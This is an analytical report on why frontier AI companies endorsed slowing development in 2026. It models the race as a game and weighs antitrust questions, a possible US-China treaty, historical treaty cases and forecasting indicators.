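In September 2026, the leaders of four developers endorsed slower progress. Each company could have slowed down alone, but the leaders called for slowing down together, and Amodei and Altman also asked for national laws. A company can have several reasons to want a rule that restricts it, but each holds only under certain conditions. If those conditions change, the company's position will probably change too.

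### Motives and their conditions

| Motive | When it leads a company to support a rule |
|---|---|
| To escape a race it cannot leave alone | The rule binds every serious rival, and cheating does not pay |
| To avoid a worse national rule | The worse rule is likely, and accepting a milder one makes it less likely |
| To burden rivals | The rule costs rivals sufficiently more than it costs the company |
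| To replace many rules with one | The new rule overrides the old ones instead of adding to them |
| To limit liability | Courts accept obeying the rule as a defence |
| To reduce a danger it believes in | The company expects the rule to work |

Two of these motives, replacing many sets of rules with one and limiting liability, are better reasons to want a national law than a treaty. A federal law can override state laws, but a treaty usually leaves each country to write its own legislation, so a developer could still face different duties in the United States and the European Union. Complying with a treaty is also unlikely to protect a company in an American court until Congress passes a law that says so.

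It is hard to tell how much a company's leaders believe in the danger. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of that concern, because he is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed its own offering, so Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, does better by that test.

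### The race as a game

A small game shows why companies might ask for a law that limits them. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to race or to pace their development. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A paces** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If laboratory B races, laboratory A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Promising to pace does not help, because each laboratory still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

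A law can help if its penalties are large enough to deter racing. Suppose an inspector catches a laboratory that races with probability d and fines it F. Racing is no longer worthwhile once the expected fine, d × F, is greater than 1. Both laboratories then pace and get a payoff of 3 each, so both may want the law even though it restricts them. A technical standard with no penalty does not change the payoffs unless customers or insurers punish companies that ignore it.

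The laboratories might manage without a law if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each paces for as long as the other does, and races for good once the other has cheated. A cheat gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If a laboratory values each round at δ times the one before, pacing pays when:

3 / (1 − δ) > 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ > 1/2

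Companies that value long-term gains and can see what their rivals are doing could limit their pace of development voluntarily, because rivals could later punish any company that sped up. Embedded evaluators would help them monitor each other. But a company might believe that the first laboratory to build AI systems able to improve themselves would gain a permanent lead. Rivals would then have no later chance to punish it, so a private agreement would break down when such systems came within reach.

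Amodei hopes that companies can also change the payoffs by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this adds a reward for pacing, which must exceed 1 to change anyone's choice. Attracting good candidates may be enough reward for publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to make up for releasing a weaker model than a competitor. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

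### Outside rivals and the threat of something worse

Now suppose a law binds A and B, but an outside laboratory may ignore it. Let q be the probability that it does, and L the loss that this causes each laboratory that obeys. Under the law A expects 3 − qL, compared with 2 if everyone races. A therefore supports the law only if:

q × L < 1

If the loss, L, is 4, A supports the rules only while it thinks the chance of cheating, q, is below 25%. Better verification raises support in two ways. A government that expects inspectors to catch it is less likely to cheat, which lowers q. Early detection also lets the others resume sooner, which lowers L.

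The threat of a worse rule works differently. Suppose a company thinks that a harsh rule costing it H will arrive with probability p. It should accept a milder rule costing C if the milder one would prevent the harsh one and:

C < p × H

If a company faces a 30% chance of a rule that would cost it 10, it should accept a milder rule that costs less than 3 and prevents the harsher one. But the milder rule may only make the harsher one less likely. If it cuts the chance from 30% to 10%, the company should accept a cost of up to 2. This is one reason companies that accept a federal law also want it to override state laws, since states could otherwise still impose the harsher rule.

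A threatened national law can also make a company want a treaty. Suppose again that L is 4, and that a foreign rival would certainly race if only American law applied, but would have a 50% chance of cheating on a treaty. A gets 2 with no rules, 1 under the treaty and −1 under the national law. It prefers no rules, but once it is convinced that the national law is coming, it should ask for the treaty. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986, when it expected American controls and wanted European producers to face controls too.

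### The antitrust suit

A private agreement to pace AI development could be illegal as well as unstable. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, and they want an injunction and triple damages, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

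The plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei wrote in an essay that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

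Competitors can publicly favour the same policy without agreeing to carry it out, so the public endorsements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement between them. The weeks of joint work are more useful to the plaintiffs, although writing safety standards together is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

Antitrust law gives companies a reason to prefer a law that sets the pace for everyone to a private agreement that does the same, because asking governments for rules is legally much safer. Since a 1961 Supreme Court case about railroads that had campaigned against the trucking industry, American courts have generally protected companies that lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their competitors.

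### The arguments over a waiver

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026.

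The argument for an antitrust waiver is that an agreement to slow innovation carries legal risk whatever its motive, so companies that are unsure of the law may avoid conversations that would make everyone safer. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one member of a panel of antitrust experts said that explicit coordination needed either an exemption or official guidance to prevent a "slippery slope".

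Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law lets regulators weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price and argued that the ban protected the public, but the Court rejected that defence. The same expert warned that new technology could make an exemption written by Congress obsolete, and said that agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

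Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was more suspicious. He said on 15 September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) agreed with him and called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

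Ferguson's argument is strong against a broad exemption but weaker against a narrow one combined with rules that don't apply to small developers, as Lehane proposed. An exemption would still let the leading companies decide among themselves how fast frontier AI advances.

Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel preferred official guidance as a compromise. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which says whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. The two agencies are also updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

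Agency guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results and incident reports. It would give them little protection if they agreed on a joint speed limit, because an agency's letter does not stop consumers from suing, as they did in September. Only Congress could remove that risk, by granting an exemption or setting the limit itself.

Whether companies receive a waiver also affects their support for a treaty. Companies that received one could try to slow down together under a private agreement and might lose interest in binding rules. If the government keeps refusing, their remaining lawful way to slow down together is for governments to require it.

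### Pacing within the American lead

As Bauschard (2026) describes it in *The Race to What?*, Amodei's condition on pacing is that developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that a Chinese developer in the lead would take the risks American companies were avoiding, or use AI to dominate democracies militarily. In the game, the loss L is small while American companies stay ahead and becomes very large once they fall behind.

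Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the lead is still about that long, American companies acting alone could gain only a quarter to half of the time he wants without losing their lead.

The companies can get the remaining time if the lead over China grows or if China slows down too. Amodei wants to pursue both, through export controls and negotiation.

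Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody has defined the "lead". One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, and the best model in September might not be the best in October. He thinks the relevant question is whether one side has a specific capability that the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack it cannot detect. The vagueness matters for a company's position because Amodei could declare the lead too small for pacing at any time, and outsiders would have no agreed measure to check his claim.

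Bauschard also warns that a growing American lead could provoke China. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. A larger lead would therefore allow more time for safety work but could increase the risk of war.

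### What a deal with China might contain

Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News reported in order of difficulty. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.

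He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. If he is right, L is small and companies could support the limit even with a fairly high risk of cheating. But the limit would be harder to verify than the missile caps, because satellites could count silos, while an outsider cannot easily tell whether people or models are doing the research inside a data centre.

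The ban on dangerous uses is the easiest to agree on because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so neither gains much by cheating. For the same reason, the ban would do little to slow the race, so a forecaster should not treat a company's support for it as support for pacing.

China's interests may be the larger obstacle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If pacing is worth 3 to a Chinese laboratory and racing is otherwise worth 2, the laboratory would still rather race if it values its chance of catching up at more than 1, because pacing gives up that chance. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get a mutual deal.

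That threat works only if China can avoid it by agreeing to a deal, and agreeing would not lift the current American chip controls. Offering to relax the controls in return for inspections would give China a reason to pace its AI development, but Amodei wants to keep them. A deal would also be more attractive to China if its developers could catch up to an agreed level before the limits began, but that would give up the lead that Amodei's condition protects.

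### Congress, investors and inspectors

The midterm results raised p, the probability of a harsher national law, above its summer level, but it will probably stay modest until a new president takes office in January 2029. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. Trump opposes robust regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

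State legislatures are a nearer threat, since Trump cannot veto their laws. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, has also argued that the commission could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm under existing law, according to Karpf. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reported that in October she called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI. These threats give companies a reason to accept a federal law, but little reason to want a treaty until they expect that law to slow them down without restricting their Chinese rivals.

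Falling share prices can make companies more or less willing to accept binding rules. AI shares dropped sharply in November, partly because investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). If investors will no longer pay for the fastest possible expansion, a rule that limits it costs companies less. But a company short of money needs new products sooner. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Under a binding rule, it would have to keep paying for these while its models improved more slowly.

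The planned public offerings add to this pressure. Anthropic was expected to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, a figure that Karpf cites as evidence of its priorities. But new shareholders could not easily force the company to abandon pacing. Its filing leaves them almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). They could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

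Verification has improved, but mostly inside American companies. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. But the evaluators' access depends on the companies' consent. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, and SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

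These tools help American companies trust one another but do little to reduce the risk that worries the companies most, that a Chinese laboratory would cheat. No Chinese frontier developer has promised foreign evaluators similar access, and the incident hotline between Washington and Beijing cannot reveal a secret training run.

### When a treaty would be better than standards

Standards appeal to companies in late 2026 because they cost little and need neither Senate approval nor a change in White House policy. If several countries base their laws on the same tests, standards can also give companies much of the benefit of a single rule. But standards without penalties cannot end an AI race, and companies that only want common tests have no reason to ask for more than standards.

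A company would have good reason to prefer a binding treaty if it expected its own government to limit it, needed more time for alignment than its lead allowed, and thought inspectors could check its foreign rivals. Only the second condition clearly holds for Anthropic today, and only if Amodei's estimate of how much time alignment needs is right. This would explain why the companies' requests for national law became firmer in 2026 while their international requests did not. It also suggests that a credible way to inspect Chinese data centres could change the companies' positions more than another warning about the danger would.

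Pressure from Washington might have a similar effect. If Congress limited the speed of AI development over the president's objections, American developers would want the same limits in China, whatever they now say about export controls.

### What could reverse the 2026 positions

A Chinese model that matched the best American ones would be the most likely cause of a reversal, because Amodei's condition would then rule out pacing. The companies could reverse their positions without changing their principles by saying that the lead had gone, much as Amodei used DeepSeek's R1 to strengthen his case for export controls in 2025. The same event might persuade another company that only a treaty could slow the race, but the companies' statements after R1 suggest that this response is less likely.

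The lawsuit could also make companies more cautious. If a judge allowed the case to proceed, lawyers would have a reason to stop executives from endorsing one another's plans, even if the executives still agreed with them. A forecaster might then mistake the effect of legal advice for a change in the executives' views. Companies should be more likely to keep making requests to Congress than joint announcements, because the law protects such requests.

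One of the four companies might stop pacing. In the game, each company gains most by racing while the others pace, and one that released a much stronger model early would put pressure on the rest. SpaceXAI and Google have given up less to pace than Anthropic and OpenAI, and would lose less by stopping.

Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and says it would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. If researchers learned to control very capable models, Anthropic and the other companies would have less reason to fear the race and might also ask for lighter rules, even if some competitors had not adopted the new methods.

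## How much weight the indicator deserves and what to watch

Companies can reverse their positions within months, so a forecaster needs to know how often industry support has come before a treaty. Fifteen past negotiations allow a rough estimate. In the table, a "strong" agreement is one that itself placed costly duties on the industry or its home states. The home government is the one whose consent mattered most to the companies.

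### Fifteen cases

| Subject | Industry position before or early in the talks | Change and lead time | Home government | Outcome | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Opposed | Accepted a global limit 12 months before | US wanted deeper cuts | Treaty, 1987, with the US | Strong |
| Chemical weapons | Little interest at first | Endorsed a treaty 63 months before; asked for wider inspections 19 months before | US in favour | Treaty, 1993, with the US | Strong |
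| Nuclear safeguards | Wanted narrow access | None | West Germany and Japan bargained, then joined | Model agreement, 1971 | Strong, with narrow inspections |
| Tobacco | Opposed | None, except in Philip Morris's public statements | US tried to weaken it | Treaty, 2003, without the US | Strong |
| Hazardous waste | Opposed | None | US opposed | Ban, 1995, without the US | Strong |
| Modified organisms | Opposed | None | US opposed | Treaty, 2000, without the US | Strong |
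| Climate, Kyoto | Mostly opposed | BP's American unit left the opposing lobby 14 months before | White House signed, Senate hostile | Treaty, 1997, without the US | Strong |
| Climate, 1992 | Opposed | None | US opposed binding targets | Treaty, with the US | Weak |
| Climate, Paris | Divided | European oil companies asked for a carbon price 6 months before | US in favour | Treaty, 2015, with the US | Weak |
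| Whaling | Had limited output privately in the 1930s | None needed | Whaling countries in favour | Treaty, 1946 | Weak |
| Bank capital (Basel II) | Wanted to use banks' own models | Asked 7 years before | Regulators came to agree | Accord without legal force, 2004 | Weak |
| Aviation emissions | Wanted one global scheme | Asked about 3 years before | US preferred it to the EU's charge | Offsetting scheme, 2016 | Weak |
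| Biological weapons | Wary of inspectors | Accepted some inspections 11 months before the talks collapsed | US rejected the draft | No agreement | None |
| Shipping emissions | Wanted a worldwide levy | Endorsed a text days before the 2025 vote | US threatened its supporters | Postponed twice | None so far |
| Plastics | Producers opposed | Buyers asked for binding rules in 2022 | Saudi Arabia, Russia and later the US opposed production limits | No agreement | None |

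An industry counts as supportive below if its leading producers or main trade association asked for or accepted international rules before the outcome. Some of the scores are debatable. Tobacco counts as opposed despite Philip Morris's statements, and Kyoto counts as opposed because BP had called drastic limits wrong. Plastics counts as opposed because the companies that wanted binding rules were buyers of plastic, not producers. Paris counts as supported, although ExxonMobil and Chevron did not sign the oil companies' letter.

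The likelihood ratio then depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict:

| Event to predict | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agreement | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A strong agreement | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.38 |
| A strong agreement that the home state joins | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.3 |

Industries supported two of the seven strong agreements, and they supported rules in six of the eight cases that ended in a weak agreement or none. The ratio of these rates is below 1, so support should lower the forecast of a strong agreement. This is not very surprising, because companies accept cheap rules more readily than expensive ones.

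An AI treaty would need the companies' home states to take part, so the relevant ratio is 1.3. That is minimal by the medical standard and is based on only three treaties. If the oil companies' letter before Paris did not count as support, the ratio would rise to 1.6.

The home government's attitude is a better guide. It opposed strong rules in seven of the fifteen cases and joined a strong agreement in none of those seven. This is partly circular, since governments rarely join what they oppose, but an AI treaty faces the same obstacle. Biological weapons and shipping are the closest cases to the situation in late 2026, because industry supported at least some international rules while Washington opposed them, and neither case has produced a treaty.

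### Why famous treaties mislead

The fifteen cases probably leave out many negotiations that failed despite industry support. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both had that support, and someone who knew only those two would conclude that it always comes before a strong treaty. But both are famous because they succeeded. If the Montreal talks had failed, historians would probably have ignored DuPont's letter of September 1986.

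Adding the missing cases can move the ratio either way. Suppose historians found ten more episodes in which an industry asked for international rules and governments did nothing. The ratio for a strong agreement that the home state joins would fall from 1.3 to 0.9. If they instead added ten industries that never asked for rules and never got any, it would rise to 2.4. But such industries would be a poor comparison for AI, where demands for rules are already prominent, so a ratio above 2 is hard to defend.

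### Current forecasts

The most specific public forecasts of an AI agreement come from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. Its question *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) concerns an agency "for oversight of transformative AI systems". *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers only whether the US and China will have signed one. *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* requires "participation from at least three G7 countries".

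The August 2025 readings below are from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. The June 2026 readings are from the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* That list gives only short titles for the questions.

| Event | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| International agency like the IAEA, before 2030 | 50%, February 2025 | 47%, June 2026 |
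| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members, before 2029 | 35%, undated | 49%, June 2026 |
| US and China party to a treaty, by 2030 | 19%, July 2025 | 16%, August 2025 |
| Treaty signed by the US and China, by 2030 | 35%, January 2025 | 26%, August 2025 |
| "US-China AI Treaty", by 2030 | See the two rows above | 12%, June 2026 |
| "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" | None | 5%, June 2026 |

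The 35% forecast for a new safety organisation is probably the earlier one, because 86 people had contributed to it, compared with 90 by June 2026.

The title "US-China AI Treaty" could refer to either of the two treaty questions, but the estimate for 2030 had fallen since August 2025 on both. The estimates for the same question were 36% by 2035 and 45% by 2040. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

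The forecasts of 47% for the agency and 5% for the AGI treaty are compatible only if many forecasters expect an agency that could not limit American or Chinese developers. The AGI treaty forecast is therefore the closest measure of the chance of a binding agreement on frontier development. A question about "any" treaty could resolve yes on a much weaker one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the Council of Europe convention the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the jurisdictions it studied negotiated or signed that convention, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

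All these readings predate September 2026, so they don't show whether forecasters reacted to the call for pacing, the Security Council speeches or the midterm elections. On 10 October, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). That bet concerned only one company, which could pause without any government agreeing to a treaty.

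Expert survey evidence suggests that governments are the more likely source of an agreement. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses to a Council on Foreign Relations survey conducted from 30 April to 16 June 2026. A plurality of respondents thought a US-China deal was the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. The survey had no question about the probability of a treaty, and 84% of respondents who gave a location were in North America. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* calls the prospect of a US-China agreement "dim".

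National action looks much more likely than an international agreement. Experts surveyed between 19 May and 10 June gave a median 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

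### An illustrative update

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, between the Metaculus figures for an AGI treaty and a broader one. Suppose also, using invented rates, that company support appears in 60% of cases that lead to a binding treaty and 30% of cases that do not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double from 0.11 to 0.22, a probability of about 18%. If the companies had stayed silent, the ratio would have been 0.4 divided by 0.7, or 0.57, and the forecast would have fallen to about 6%.

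A hostile home government lowers the estimated odds of a strong agreement. Among the fifteen cases, the home government was hostile in none of the three that produced a strong agreement it joined, and in seven of the other twelve. Taken literally, these counts would mean that hostility rules out such an agreement, but three cases are too few to establish that. After a common small-sample correction, which adds half a case to each cell of the two-by-two table, hostility appears in 12.5% of the successes and 58% of the other cases, a likelihood ratio of about 0.22.

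| Evidence | Ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company support, invented rates | 2 | 18% | 10% |
| The same, with a hostile home government | 0.43 | 5% | 2% |
| Company support, ratio from the cases | 1.3 | 13% | 7% |
| The same, with a hostile home government | 0.29 | 3% | 2% |

The rows with a hostile government apply only if the starting figure doesn't already reflect the government's attitude. Metaculus forecasters knew in June 2026 that Washington opposed global governance of AI, so applying those rows to their 5% would count the same fact twice. Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that company and government positions vary independently, which is doubtful because companies often follow governments.

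Counting each company separately would be a worse mistake. If a forecaster treated the four developers that endorsed pacing in September as four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 16 and a 10% forecast would rise to 64%. The other three chief executives agreed with Amodei within a day, so the four statements are closer to one sign than to four.

Forecasters could estimate the ratio without historical data by answering conditional questions. For example, giving a treaty a 5% chance overall and an 8% chance if Meta asked for binding international rules would imply a ratio of about 1.7 for Meta's request. AI forecasting systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

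### Which shifts to watch

The shifts below are ranked by how much each should raise the forecast. The ranking is a judgment, because most of these shifts are too rare to have a measured likelihood ratio.

| Shift | What would count | Where it would appear | False signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A Chinese frontier developer accepts foreign inspectors | Agreement to regular visits by a team with foreign members | Company statements, Chinese government announcements, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai | Another voluntary safety pledge |
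| 2. An American developer accepts international inspectors | Agreement to routine visits by a team it did not choose, possibly including Chinese nationals | Safety frameworks, testimony to Congress | Evaluators the company can dismiss, or visits only after an accident |
| 3. A developer lobbies Washington for a named international agreement | A lobbying report that names it, plus a letter stating the company's side | Quarterly federal lobbying reports, letters to Senate committees | "International AI policy" as a topic, or lobbying on export controls |
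| 4. A hold-out changes its position | Meta asks for binding international rules, or Nvidia accepts tracking of its chips under a treaty | Testimony, replies to government consultations | Meta joining another voluntary scheme, or Nvidia accepting tracking only in return for sales to China |
| 5. Draft treaty text replaces "eventually" | Thresholds, an inspecting body, penalties and a starting date | Company websites, submissions to UN meetings | A text that takes effect only after every developer has joined |
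| 6. A trade association changes its line | Endorsement of a specific text | Letters, consultation replies | A request for "global rules" |
| 7. Donors stop funding groups that oppose strict rules | Large donors to Leading the Future stop giving and explain why | Federal Election Commission reports | A pause after an election, or gifts through groups that hide their donors |

A Chinese developer comes first because its request would probably reveal a decision in Beijing that outsiders could not yet see. The request would be useful to forecasters even though it would mostly reflect that decision rather than influence it. Joining a Chinese-led body would be weaker evidence. Beijing is already building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and a company could join it without opening its data centres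 to anyone.

Companies' acceptance of routine inspections ranks second because chemical companies accepted them before governments agreed on a treaty, while drug companies refused them before the talks on biological weapons collapsed. Using evaluators chosen by the company is a useful trial, but an American developer would give up much more control over its secrets by accepting inspectors it had not chosen.

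Lobbying for a named agreement would be evidence that a company is using its influence in Washington for the policy it praises in public. A lobbying report alone would not show whether the company supported or opposed the agreement. There is no obvious treaty for developers to name yet, so this kind of lobbying is unlikely before governments start negotiating. After that, it would be useful mainly as evidence that the Senate might approve the resulting agreement.

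Meta's support for international regulation would be credible because the company has opposed much weaker rules for years. Nvidia's support would remove a practical obstacle, because its records could help inspectors find AI chips. Either change should count for more than another speech by Amodei or Altman.

Draft text ranks lower than it might seem to deserve, because a company can write a demanding treaty that it expects no government to accept. It is still useful because others can check the details. Scher and colleagues' draft is a useful comparison. They set out implementation in stages and admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry. A company text that mentioned no drawbacks would deserve suspicion. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a smaller step, in which developers turn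 the safety conditions they set for releasing a model into conditions under which an international agreement could relax its limits. A developer that did this would be stating what evidence should allow development to resume.

A change in a trade association's position ranks low among the signals to watch because it does little to distinguish successes from failures. Associations played a part in the ozone and chemical weapons cases, but they also represented the shipowners, airlines and banks whose support was followed by weak rules or none. An association's endorsement of a specific text would be more informative, especially if its members included companies that had opposed the rules.

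Campaign money comes last because it mostly concerns national and state law. Contributions will also fall in 2027 because the election will be over, so it is more useful to compare them with the same point in the previous election cycle. A donor who publicly broke with Leading the Future would be easier to interpret than one who quietly stopped giving.

### Signs that should lower the forecast

The clearest negative sign is a company narrowing its request from binding rules to standards. OpenAI has already done this by asking for something like the IAEA in February 2026 and then for optional standards in September. A forecaster who raised the odds of a treaty in February should have reversed that increase by September. Shipping associations retreated in a similar way when they stopped endorsing a particular text and asked for "global rules" instead.

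Some retreats would be harder to notice because a company could keep its headline request. It might insist that every developer in the world join first, or that international rules wait for a federal law that Congress shows no sign of passing. The planned self-regulatory body might also drop independent audits from its final rules, as the tobacco companies did with their voluntary code.

The forecast should also fall if the companies receive an antitrust exemption and then stop asking governments for limits, or if Amodei announces that the American lead over China has become too small for pacing.

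Under the 24-month window, the September 2026 statements become a false alarm if governments have not reached a binding agreement by September 2028, four months before the next US president takes office. A forecaster who thinks a new administration could change the outcome should choose a longer window now and accept more false alarms from the earlier cases as well. Extending the window after the deadline would mean the indicator could never fail.
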